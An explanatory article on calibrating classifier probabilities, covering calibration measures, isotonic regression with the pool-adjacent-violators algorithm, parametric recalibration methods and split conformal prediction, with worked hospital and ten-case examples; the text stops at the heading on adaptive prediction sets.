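# Calibrating classifier probabilities with isotonic regression and conformal prediction

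## What does it mean for a predicted probability to be reliable?

A classifier is a statistical model that assigns cases to classes, such as malignant and benign tumours, or spam and ordinary email. Most classifiers compute a score for each case and then compare it with a cut-off. Scores that run from 0 to 1 are often not accurate probabilities, though people naturally read them that way. Flach, in *The Why and How of Classifier Calibration*, traces concern about this problem to weather forecasters around 1950, who wanted rain to follow a forecast of 70% on 70% of occasions. Two remedies are now widely used: isotonic regression, which turns the score into a better probability, and conformal prediction, which turns it into a set of labels that contains the true one at a chosen rate. Both learn from labelled cases that were not used to train the classifier.

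Suppose a hospital's model predicts a 20% risk of a complication for each of 100 patients, and 35 of them have it. This shows that the model is wrong, because if each patient's true risk were 20%, 35 or more would have the complication in fewer than one in a thousand such groups. A single patient's outcome couldn't show this, since a 20% risk is compatible with either outcome.

Calibration is the name for the agreement that fails here. Write f(X) for the model's prediction from a case's features X, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The model is calibrated if, for every value that f(X) takes,

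E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the event rate among all cases that share a prediction. For the 100 patients, the left side is 0.35 and the right side is 0.20.

A calibrated probability therefore describes a group, and the group depends on the model. Gopalan and Hu (2025), in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, point out that one calibrated model can put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30% without contradiction, since each number is a frequency over a different collection of days. Calibration does provide a simple rule for decisions. In their example, carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and going without one in the rain incurs a loss of 0.9, so anyone who knew the true probabilities would carry it whenever the chance of rain reached 10%. Someone with only a calibrated forecast should use the same cut-off, but the best cut-off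 for an uncalibrated forecast could be different.

### Calibration and discrimination

Discrimination is a model's ability to separate positive from negative cases. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case has a higher score than a randomly chosen negative case, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means a perfect ranking.

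A model can easily be calibrated without discriminating between patients. If 40% of all patients have the complication, a model that predicts 40% for everyone is calibrated but doesn't help decide which patients to watch. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, note that this constant prediction and the true probability given all the features, E[Y | X], are both perfectly calibrated.

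The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) imagine dividing every probability from the ADNEX model, which estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, by 100. The AUC would stay at 0.91, but even a woman at extremely high risk would get a probability below the threshold for advanced surgery.

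Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of two British models of cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were 0.771 and 0.776, a trivial advantage for NICE Framingham. But NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the traditional 20% threshold for treatment it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, against 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2. Anyone choosing by AUC alone would have picked the model that leads to overtreatment. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in cardiac surgery, reports that appraisals across medicine still find calibration to be the measure researchers most often omit.

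### Reliability diagrams, intercepts and slopes

A reliability diagram plots observed frequency against predicted probability, so a calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. Few cases share the same prediction, so the analyst usually groups cases into bins and plots each bin's event rate against its mean prediction.

The choice of bins can change whether forecasts look calibrated. Flach uses an example with only eight forecasts: 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. The event occurs only after the forecasts of 0.4, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. With two bins of four, the mean predictions are 0.25 and 0.75 and the observed rates are 1/4 and 3/4, so both points fall exactly on the diagonal. With bins of two, two, three and one, all four points miss it; the second bin has a mean prediction of 0.35 and an observed rate of 0.5. A smoothed curve avoids bins, but the analyst then has to choose a smoother.

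Two numbers summarise the most common errors. They come from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the log-odds of the predictions, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

logit(P(Y = 1)) = a + b · logit(f(X)).

The calibration slope is b, with a target of 1. The calibration intercept is the value of a when the analyst fixes b at 1, and its target is 0. A positive intercept means the predictions are too low on average. For the 100 patients, the intercept is logit(0.35) − logit(0.20), or about 0.77.

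If the same model gives another 100 patients a 60% risk and 45 of them have the complication, the predictions add up to 20 + 60 = 80 complications, and 35 + 45 = 80 occur, so the intercept over all 200 patients is exactly 0. The slope is 0.23, because the log-odds of the predictions differ by 1.79 between the two groups, while the log-odds of the observed rates differ by only 0.42. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme: too low for low-risk patients and too high for high-risk patients. Overfitting, in which a model picks up random noise in its training data, typically causes this.

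Real models show both kinds of error. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, the intercept was 0.81 and the slope 0.93, so the spread of the predicted risks was about right, but they were too low overall. A model of coronary artery disease, tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, had an intercept of −1.04 and a slope of 0.63, so its predicted risks were too high overall and too extreme.

In their 2019 paper, Van Calster and colleagues describe four increasingly strict levels of calibration:

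- Mean calibration: the average prediction matches the overall event rate.
- Weak calibration: the intercept and slope are also on target.
- Moderate calibration: the equation above holds at every predicted value.
- Strong calibration: the prediction is right for every combination of features, a goal they call utopic.

The model with 200 patients meets the standard for mean calibration but not for weak calibration. Even an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 would not guarantee moderate calibration, since the curve can still deviate from the diagonal in either direction. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026), a simulation with known true risks, allows an error of 0.01 in the average prediction and 0.1 in the intercept and slope. These thresholds are conventions, and the study also reports its results with all of them halved and doubled.

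### Proper scoring rules

Some measures compare each prediction directly with its outcome. The Brier score is the average squared difference, and log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

Brier score = mean of (f(X) − Y)²

log loss = mean of −[Y ln f(X) + (1 − Y) ln(1 − f(X))]

For the 100 patients at 20%, the Brier score is 0.35 × 0.8² + 0.65 × 0.2² = 0.25, and the log loss is 0.708. A prediction of 35% would have lowered them to 0.2275 and 0.647, the best scores any single prediction could achieve for this group. If the true rate is p and the model reports q, the derivative of the expected Brier score with respect to q is 2(q − p), which is zero only at q = p. A scoring rule is proper if reporting the true probability gives the best score on average. The Brier score and log loss are both proper.

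Any proper score splits into two parts. Write C for E[Y | f(X)], the observed rate behind each prediction. Then

Brier score = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)].

The first term is the calibration error, here (0.20 − 0.35)² = 0.0225. The second is the refinement error, here 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275, which remains because the model gives the same probability to patients who will have the complication and patients who will not. For log loss, the calibration error is 0.061 and the refinement error is 0.647. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, interpret the calibration error as the amount by which the best possible remapping of the predictions would reduce the loss, and the refinement error as the loss that would remain. Post-hoc calibration, which adjusts the outputs of a finished classifier without retraining it, can therefore remove the calibration error but not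 reduce the refinement error.

Over all 200 patients, the model's Brier score is 0.26, of which 0.0225 is calibration error. Predicting 40% for everyone would give a better score, 0.24, even though the model ranks patients slightly better than chance (its AUC is 0.55). Correcting the model's probabilities would bring its score to 0.2375, slightly better than the constant prediction. The Brier score doesn't measure calibration alone, because it also depends on how well a model separates the classes. *Probability calibration*, a guide for the Python library scikit-learn, points out that a model with a lower Brier score can be worse calibrated if it separates the classes much better.

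### The trouble with expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers more often report expected calibration error (ECE), the average of |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)|. In practice they estimate it from bins:

binned ECE = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |event rate in the bin − mean prediction in the bin|.

With one bin for each group of patients, this gives 0.15. With all 200 patients in one bin it gives 0, because the errors cancel. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that for any set of bins and any model with continuous, one-to-one outputs, there is a data distribution where the binned error is 0 but the true error is at least 0.49. That is a worst case, but they also found the effect in an ordinary image classifier, where the error was about 0.02 when measured with 15 bins, and finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

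Finer bins cause the opposite problem because each holds fewer cases. A bin of 13 cases with a true rate of 50% will show a gap of about 0.11 on average by chance, and because ECE uses absolute values, it counts every such gap as error. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated model with 200 cases and 15 bins, and binned ECE was consistently large. The bias also led to poor choices of recalibration method. When they used binned ECE to choose among three methods for each of ten image classifiers, the choice matched the one based on their best estimate of the true error only three times. With a variant that sets the number of bins from the data, it matched seven times.

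More data does not fully solve this, because a tiny change in a model's predictions can cause a large change in its ECE. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives an example. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, let the event occur exactly when X lies between 0.25 and 0.75, and let the model predict 0.5 for every case. Its ECE is 0. Now change the predictions very slightly, so that each value of X gets a different prediction. The event rate for each prediction is now either 0 or 1, and the ECE rises to 0.5.

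Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, stress that no estimator of expected calibration error (ECE) can be accurate for every distribution, however large the sample. Their substitute, which doesn't use bins, sorts the cases by prediction, multiplies each case's error, Y − f(X), by its neighbour's, and averages the products. The random parts of neighbours' errors are independent and average out, but miscalibration that neighbours share remains in the average. This works well when the calibration curve is reasonably smooth, which is plausible for most classifiers.

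Even a perfect estimate of expected calibration error (ECE) would not measure refinement, which is how well the predictions separate the classes. Flach compares two models on 20 positive and 10 negative cases. One gives every case a 2/3 probability of being positive, for an ECE of 0 and a log loss of 0.6365. The other always gives the true class a probability of 0.9, for an ECE of 0.1 and a log loss of 0.1054. The first model has the better ECE even though it does not distinguish positive cases from negative ones. For this reason, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) ranks recalibration methods by the improvement in Brier score and keeps ECE as a diagnostic.

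### Why raw scores go wrong

The errors vary with how the classifier works. Support vector machines depend mostly on the hard cases near the boundary between classes, and their scores bunch in the middle of the range when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. These scores are underconfident, meaning that the model separates the classes better than they indicate. Boosted trees show the same pattern.

Random forests are also underconfident, for a different reason. A forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so it can output 0 only if every tree does. Noise in the individual trees can only move the average up from 0 or down from 1. Naive Bayes classifiers are overconfident. They treat features as independent, so they count overlapping evidence twice, which pushes probabilities towards 0 and 1.

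Deep neural networks' reputation for overconfidence, which they earned after a well-known 2017 study by Guo and colleagues, is partly out of date. Berta and colleagues cite later work in which large models trained in a single pass over a great deal of data are often well calibrated without adjustment. Fine-tuning such a model for a specific task can undo this calibration, because repeated passes over a smaller dataset bring back the risk of overfitting.

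Analysts sometimes cause miscalibration themselves when an event is rare, because they often give positive cases extra weight in training or resample until the classes balance. If 10% of patients have the event and each positive case counts nine times, the predicted odds rise roughly ninefold, and a patient with a true risk of 10% gets a prediction of about 50%. *Foot Posture Outweighs Habitual Footwear in Discriminating Concurrent Lower-Limb Pain in Children*, a 2026 study, reports a model that discriminated very well but whose high-end risks stayed too extreme even after isotonic regression, and attributes this to class weighting. Weighting is probably only part of the explanation, because it mostly inflates probabilities without reordering them, and isotonic regression can undo that kind of distortion if it has enough cases.

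### Training, calibration and test sets

Correcting any of these errors requires labelled data, which the analyst splits into three non-overlapping sets. The analyst fits the classifier on the training set, learns the correction on the calibration set without changing the classifier, and evaluates the corrected predictions on the test set.

If the calibration set overlaps with the training set, the correction is fitted partly to scores that match the outcomes better than they would on new cases. For example, a classifier may have partly memorised its training data, so that every training case with a score of 0.9 is positive. A correction fitted to those cases would map 0.9 to 1. If only 70% of new patients with a score of 0.9 are positive, the correction makes the overconfidence worse.

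Reusing the calibration set as the test set is a subtler mistake. The correction has already been fitted to that sample's random variation, so its errors there look smaller than they are. Isotonic regression is an extreme case. On its own calibration set, each probability it outputs equals the observed rate among the cases that receive it, so the measured calibration error is zero however poorly calibrated the probabilities are on new cases. The test set also has to be large enough. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 cases with the event and 200 without for a precise calibration curve.

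In conformal prediction, "calibration" sometimes has a second meaning: using a held-out calibration set to choose the threshold that determines which labels go into the prediction set. This step doesn't change the predicted probabilities. The developers of MAPIE, a Python library that offers both kinds of method, prefer to call it "conformalization", and their documentation page *Calibration* treats calibration and conformalization as solutions to different problems. In the hospital example, the conformal step would leave the predicted probability at 20%, although 35 of the 100 patients would still have the complication.

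## How does isotonic regression turn scores into probabilities?

Unlike the conformal step, isotonic regression changes the predicted probability. If it were fitted to the 200 hospital patients, it would replace 20% with 35% and 60% with 45%, the rates at which those two groups had the complication. But most classifiers give nearly every case a different score, so there are no ready-made groups to count. Isotonic regression forms the groups from the data, assuming that a higher score never means a lower probability.

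Sort the n calibration cases by score and call their labels y₁, …, yₙ. The method chooses the fitted probabilities r₁, …, rₙ that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)², subject to r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₙ.

Without the constraint that probabilities never fall as scores rise, the best fit would copy the labels. The constraint doesn't require the analyst to choose a curve or tune anything. Only the order of the scores affects the fit, as Brümmer and du Preez (2013) point out in *The PAV Algorithm Optimizes Binary Proper Scoring Rules*. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, for example, squaring them all would leave the fit unchanged. Isotonic regression can therefore undo any distortion that keeps the cases in the right order.

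### Pooling adjacent violators

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm solves this problem exactly. It starts with the labels as the fitted values and finds a case whose value is higher than the next one's. It merges the two cases into a block and replaces both values with their average. If the average is out of order with a neighbouring value, that neighbour joins the block, and every case in the block takes the new average. The algorithm repeats this until the values never decrease. Cases that share a score start as one block.

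To see why averaging is right, suppose a label of 1 comes just before a label of 0. The fitted values can't decrease, so they can't be 1 and then 0. The closest allowed values are equal, and (1 − r)² + r² is smallest when their shared value r is 1/2, the average of the two labels.

Ten calibration cases illustrate the whole procedure. Their scores run from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.1, and the first row gives their labels.

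| Step | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with the labels | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.25 and 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.45 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Pool 0.65 and 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 0.55 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

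The final fit has blocks of 2, 3, 3 and 2 cases, with probabilities of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Once the cases are sorted, the running time is proportional to their number.

Plotting the number of positive cases so far against the number of cases so far, and stretching a string tight underneath the points, gives the same answer. For the ten cases, the string bends at (2, 0), (5, 1) and (8, 3), and the slopes of its four segments are the probabilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) use this graphical form to speed up their own method in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*.

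In *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*, Ayer, Brunk and colleagues (1955) derived the isotonic regression algorithm as a way to compute the maximum-likelihood estimate of a series of probabilities whose order is known, with biological assays as one application. Platt (1999) fitted a logistic curve to the outputs of support vector machines to turn them into probabilities. Zadrozny and Elkan proposed calibrating classifiers with histogram binning in 2001 and with isotonic regression in 2002.

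Maximising likelihood is the same as minimising log loss, so the 1955 result already showed that one fit is best for both log loss and squared error. Brümmer and du Preez proved that the same fit is best for every proper scoring rule in a broad class, including the loss from wrong decisions at any fixed threshold. The same isotonic fit is therefore best for a hospital that treats patients above 10% predicted risk and for one that treats them above 50%.

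### Block averages and ties

Each fitted value is the observed event rate in its block. *Classifier Calibration with ROC-Regularized Isotonic Regression* (Berta, Bach and Jordan, 2024) describes isotonic regression as binning in which the data determine the boundaries. The method lowers the Brier score on the ten cases from 0.1825 to 0.1333, but it was fitted to those same cases. A block of three cases gives only a rough estimate of the event rate. If the true rate were 60%, three cases would contain at most one event about 35% of the time.

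Pooling also creates ties. The cases the classifier scored at 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 now all have a probability of 1/3. On the calibration set, this can't lower the AUC, because the algorithm pools cases whose labels contradict their order. The raw scores put 20 of the 25 positive–negative pairs in the right order. Isotonic regression turns four of the other five pairs into ties, which raises the AUC from 0.80 to 0.88. Berta and colleagues proved that, in general, the new ROC curve is the convex hull of the old one, so it fills in every dent.

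Isotonic regression can lower the AUC on new cases by creating ties. If patients with a score of 0.45 really are at higher risk than patients with a score of 0.25, giving both groups the same probability discards that information. Menon, Jiang and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss*, suggest using the original scores to break ties when the order matters.

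### New scores, and predictions of exactly 0 or 1

The least-squares problem determines probabilities only at the calibration scores. A new score of 0.20 falls between calibration scores with fitted probabilities of 0 and 1/3, so any value from 0 to 1/3 would keep the function non-decreasing. One convention is to use a step function, which jumps somewhere in the gap. Another is to interpolate linearly between neighbouring calibration scores, which gives 1/6. *Beyond sigmoids* (Kull, Silva Filho and Flach, 2017) reports that the scikit-learn implementation it used interpolates this way. A score of 0.40 gets 1/3 under either convention because both of its neighbours are in the same block.

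Scores outside the calibration range usually get the first or last fitted value. Every new case with a score of 0.85 or more then gets a probability of exactly 1, based on two calibration cases. If one of these new cases is negative, its log loss is −ln(1 − 1), which is infinite, and so is the average over any test set that contains it. The same case adds only 1 to the sum of squared errors that the Brier score averages.

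This happens with real data too. Vovk and colleagues trained six kinds of classifier on 4,000 cases from a standard public dataset and calibrated them on another 1,000. Isotonic regression had an infinite log loss with all six. Its Brier scores were unremarkable, and for several classifiers they were better than those of Platt's method. Infinite losses were still common when they used all 32,561 training cases. A larger calibration set makes the end blocks more reliable, but they can still contain only one class, and a larger test set is more likely to include a case of the other class that falls in one of them.

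One simple fix is to clip the probabilities, for example to between 0.001 and 0.999. A case whose outcome contradicts one of these extreme probabilities then has a log loss of 6.9, but that figure depends entirely on the limit the analyst chose. A reviewer of the paper by Vovk and colleagues proposed adding two artificial cases instead, a positive one below every score and a negative one above every score. This would barely affect the middle of the curve with thousands of cases, but with only ten it changes the whole fit, giving the lower five cases a probability of 1/3 and the upper five 2/3.

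### When the true relation is not monotone

Suppose a classifier gives three equally common scores, and the true rates of positive cases, from the lowest score to the highest, are 20%, 60% and 40%. With plenty of data, isotonic regression pools the last two groups and predicts 20%, 50% and 50%. These predictions are calibrated, since half of the cases given 50% are positive. But the corrected probabilities don't show that the two pooled groups have different rates.

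In the extreme case, the score ranks cases backwards. If the labels of the ten cases were in the opposite order, the algorithm would pool all ten into one block and predict 50% for each. Menon and colleagues conclude that a classifier meant for isotonic regression should be trained to rank well. They show that if its ranking is the best possible, calibrating it recovers the true probability of every case.

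### Curves and bins

Other post-hoc methods make different assumptions about the shape of the error. In the formulas below, s is a score between 0 and 1, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. The remaining letters are parameters, which the analyst normally chooses to minimise log loss on the calibration set.

| Method | Corrected probability | Errors it can correct |
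|---|---|---|
| Histogram binning | Event rate in the bin that contains s | Any shape, but only as finely as the bins allow |
| Platt scaling | σ(αs + β) | Scores that bunch in the middle |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | σ(α logit(s) + β) | Risks too high or low overall, too extreme or too moderate |
| Temperature scaling | σ(logit(s)/T) | Risks too extreme or too moderate, equally on both sides of 0.5 |
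| Beta calibration | σ(a ln s − b ln(1 − s) + c) | The same as Platt scaling on log-odds, but with different corrections at the two ends |
| Centred isotonic regression | Straight lines between block centres | Any increasing shape |

**Histogram binning** fixes the bins in advance, with either equal widths or equal numbers of cases. In the ten-case example, two bins give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, five bins give 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, and ten bins reproduce the labels. Because binning doesn't assume that risk rises with the score, it can fit a relation that rises and then falls, but it can also fit noise. Berta, Bach and Jordan compared it with isotonic regression on a logistic regression model for two types of forest cover. Histogram binning overfitted the calibration set as they made the bins finer. Isotonic regression did not, and it reached a lower log loss with fewer bins.

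**Platt scaling** fits an S-shaped curve. Its form follows from an assumption about the scores: within each class they have a normal distribution, with means m₁ and m₀ and the same variance v. The logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is then

((m₁ − m₀)/v) × (s − (m₁ + m₀)/2),

a straight line in s, and the logistic function turns a straight line in log-odds into an S-shaped curve. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, found a distortion of this shape in boosted trees.

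On the ten cases, Platt scaling gives 0.12 at the lowest score and 0.88 at the highest, while isotonic regression gives 0 and 1. Platt recommended softening the labels before the fit. With k₊ positive and k₋ negative cases, each positive label becomes (k₊ + 1)/(k₊ + 2) and each negative label becomes 1/(k₋ + 2). For the ten cases these are 6/7 and 1/7, and the corrected probabilities shrink to between 0.22 and 0.78. Softened labels keep every prediction strictly between 0 and 1, so the log loss is always finite.

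Platt scaling's assumed S-shape can be wrong. Its curve can't be a straight diagonal line, so it can make an already calibrated model worse. Kull and colleagues show this with a naive Bayes classifier whose raw probabilities were quite good. Platt scaling worsened both its Brier score and its log loss. More data doesn't fix this kind of error. In theory, as a support vector machine is trained on more data, its scores for uncertain cases cluster around −1 and 1, and a logistic curve can give them only about two different probabilities. Vovk and colleagues calculate that if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best such curve has a log loss of 0.81 bits, compared with 0.72 for the true probabilities. Isotonic regression could still use the order of the slightly different scores within each cluster.

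Fitting the curve to log-odds solves the problem with calibrated models, because α = 1 and β = 0 leave every probability unchanged. The same regression gives the calibration intercept and slope, but here it corrects the predictions. For the hospital patients, it gives α = 0.23 and β = −0.30, which change predictions of 20% and 60% to 35% and 45%. With log-odds, the ten-case fit now runs from 0.06 to 0.94.

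**Temperature scaling** keeps only the slope. A temperature T above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes them away from 0.5. It works well for errors like those of a naive Bayes classifier that counts the same evidence twice. If the classes are equally common and one feature justifies a probability of 80%, two copies of that feature produce 94%, and T = 2 restores the 80%. But temperature scaling leaves a prediction of 0.5 unchanged and can't move any other prediction across it, so it couldn't correct the hospital's 60% to 45%.

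**Beta calibration** has three parameters, a, b and c. Kull and colleagues derived it by assuming that the scores within each class follow a beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1, as probabilities do. They require a and b to be at least 0 so that the curve never falls. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) notes that setting a = b gives Platt scaling on log-odds, and that also setting c = 0 gives temperature scaling. When a and b differ, the curve can correct low risks strongly and high risks only a little. It can also take an inverse-S shape, which suits boosted classifiers such as AdaBoost when they produce scores close to 0 and 1.

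Even a curve with three parameters can take only some shapes. If the true risk is flat at low scores, jumps at 0.3, stays flat and jumps again at 0.7, none of these smooth curves could follow it, but isotonic regression could, given enough cases. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, suggests methods that don't assume a fixed curve shape for such severe distortions.

**Centred isotonic regression** keeps the blocks but removes most of the flat stretches. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, developed it for studies of drug doses, where researchers usually expect a higher dose to produce a strictly higher response rate. The method places each block's average at the block's mean score and joins these points with straight lines. In the ten-case example, the cases at 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45 get 1/6, 1/3 and 4/9 instead of all getting 1/3, which preserves the classifier's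 ranking. But the method leaves runs of 0s and 1s in place, so cases above 0.85 still get a probability of 1, and one case with the opposite outcome still makes the log loss infinite.

### More than two classes

Isotonic regression needs cases in a single order, and a classifier with several classes gives each case several scores. The usual extension is one-versus-rest calibration. For each class k, the analyst labels cases of that class 1 and all others 0, and fits a separate function gₖ to the classifier's probability pₖ for that class. The results rarely add up to 1, so the last step divides each by their total:

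corrected probability of class k = gₖ(pₖ) / Σⱼ gⱼ(pⱼ).

If the three fits for a case give 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3, dividing by their sum of 1.2 gives 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Each fit matched its own class's probabilities to observed rates, but the division then changes those probabilities. In *Improving Multi-Class Calibration through Normalization-Aware Isotonic Techniques*, Arad and Rosset (2025) identify the main flaw as fitting each function without accounting for this division. Each fit also uses only its own class's score, so the function for the first class gives the same output for the predictions (0.8, 0.2, 0) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), even if that class is more common after one than after the other. With many classes, each fit also has few positive cases.

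Arad and Rosset ranked eight options, including no calibration, on seven text and image datasets. One-versus-rest isotonic regression ranked below no calibration on five of the seven by log loss, but above it on five by Brier score. Probabilities at or near 0 are a likely reason for the difference, since log loss penalizes them far more heavily than Brier score does when they are wrong. The method also did well on some datasets by calibration error measured separately for each class, which is close to what the separate fits are meant to reduce.

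Temperature scaling avoids the division problem. It divides the logarithms of all the class probabilities by the same T, then converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1, so the fit takes the rescaling into account. The most probable class stays the same. Arad and Rosset's main alternative applies this idea to isotonic regression by fitting one increasing function for all classes and including the division in the log loss that it minimises. This method ranked ahead of temperature scaling by log loss on six of the seven datasets. However, the optimisation problem is harder and no longer convex, so pool-adjacent-violators cannot solve it directly.

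## How does conformal prediction turn scores into sets of labels?

Conformal prediction uses the calibration set to decide how improbable a label must be before the method rules it out. The labels that remain form the prediction set. The analyst picks an error rate α in advance, and the set then contains the true label with probability at least 1 − α, which is 90% when α = 0.1. The method works the same way for any number of classes because it doesn't correct the probabilities and so never has to make them add up to 1.

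*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* dates the method's earliest form to 1998 work by Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, and the split version to a 2002 paper by Papadopoulos and colleagues. Split conformal prediction trains the classifier once and calibrates on separate cases, so it takes little compute, and most practical work relies on it. Full conformal prediction needs no separate calibration cases but retrains the classifier for every candidate label.

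### From calibration cases to a threshold

The method needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher the worse the label y fits a case with features x. A common choice is one minus the classifier's probability for the label:

s(x, y) = 1 − p(y | x).

The procedure then has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the training set.
2. Compute the nonconformity score of the true label for each of the n calibration cases.
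3. Sort these n values and take the one with rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, counting from the smallest, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. This value is the threshold q.
4. For a new case, compute the nonconformity score of every possible label and keep each label whose value is q or less.

Suppose there are 19 calibration cases and α = 0.1. Then k = 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the 18th smallest nonconformity score is 0.72, a label stays in the set when its score is at most 0.72, which means its probability is at least 0.28.

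For a new case with three possible labels, the classifier gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. Their nonconformity scores are 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90. Only the third exceeds the threshold, so the set contains the first two labels. In a two-class problem with the same threshold, the set for a case with a 0.60 probability of the event contains both labels, because "no event" still has a probability of 0.40. If the event's probability is 0.80, "no event" has a probability of only 0.20, and the set contains only the event.

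Another way to describe the procedure is as a hypothesis test for each label. The p-value of a label is

(1 + number of calibration cases with a nonconformity score of at least s(x, y)) / (n + 1),

and the set keeps every label whose p-value is above α. In the three-class example, the two largest calibration values are both at least 0.72, so the label at 0.70 has a p-value of at least 3/20 and stays. At most one calibration value can reach 0.90, so the third label has a p-value of at most 2/20 and goes. These p-values measure how unusual a label would look beside the calibration cases. They aren't probabilities of the labels, and they don't add up to 1.

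### Why coverage holds

The proof assumes only that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population satisfy this, and so do draws without replacement from a fixed pool.

If we knew the new case's true label, we could sort its nonconformity score together with the n calibration scores. If there are no ties, exchangeability makes the new score equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 positions, so it lands in one of the first k with probability k/(n + 1).

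Landing there is the same as having the true label in the set. If the new value is among the k smallest of all n + 1, at most k − 1 calibration values lie below it, so it is no higher than q, the kth smallest calibration value. If it lands further up, at least k calibration values lie below it, and q is one of them. Therefore

P(the set contains the true label) = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (n + 1).

Rounding up can't take the right side below 1 − α, and it adds less than 1 to the numerator, so

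1 − α ≤ coverage ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Coverage is exactly 90% (18/20) with 19 calibration cases and about 90.1% (91/101) with 100. Ties can only raise coverage, because a label whose score equals the threshold stays in the set. The lower bound therefore always holds, but the upper bound is guaranteed only when no scores tie.

The n + 1 in the formula matters most in small samples. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, the formula sets the threshold at the tenth smallest value, and a new case would fall at or below it 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time. The ninth smallest value covers 90% of the calibration cases, but a new case would fall at or below it only 9 times in 11, or 82% of the time. With eight cases or fewer, k is larger than n, and the method has to keep every label.

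As with isotonic regression, the calibration cases must be separate from the training cases, or the threshold will usually be too low. The 90% is an average over calibration sets and new cases, and is not guaranteed for any one patient or calibration set.

### Large sets and empty sets

The proof doesn't require the classifier to be accurate. Suppose a classifier for ten equally common classes outputs pure noise. Its sets still contain the true label at least 90% of the time, but because the scores carry no information about the label, the sets must include at least nine of the ten labels on average. We can therefore distinguish a good classifier from a bad one by the size of their sets, but not by their coverage.

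The hospital model from earlier, which predicted 20% for 100 patients and 60% for another 100, barely ranked patients better than chance. Calibrating on those 200 patients with α = 0.1 gives k = 181 and a threshold of 0.80, so each set includes every label with a probability of at least 0.20. Every patient then gets both labels, "complication" and "no complication". Coverage is 100% instead of 90% because 35 patients tie at the threshold. Since all the sets are identical, they don't help the hospital choose whom to watch.

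In a binary problem, conformal prediction can output either label alone, both labels, or neither. Which ones occur depends on the threshold. The table compares the threshold of 0.72 with one of 0.15, which a much more accurate classifier might have.

| Predicted probability of the event | Set when q = 0.72 | Set when q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | No event | No event |
| 0.20 | No event | Empty |
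| 0.60 | Both labels | Empty |
| 0.80 | Event | Empty |
| 0.90 | Event | Event |

A set with both labels means that the method can't rule out either one at the chosen error rate. An empty set is always wrong, because one of the two labels must be true. Empty sets appear when the classifier would exceed the target coverage even if every set held only the most probable label. The threshold is then so strict that cases with probabilities near 0.5 get neither label. With this nonconformity score, a threshold of 0.5 or more rules out empty sets and a lower one rules out sets with both labels, so a single threshold never produces both. An analyst who doesn't want empty sets can put the most probable label back, which never reduces coverage.

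According to MAPIE's *Theoretical Description*, prediction sets are often much less informative with two classes than with many. Cutting a thousand possible labels to three is useful even if the three remain hard to separate. With two classes, the only informative set is a single label, which doesn't distinguish a patient with a predicted probability of 0.80 from one with 0.99.

### Adaptive prediction sets

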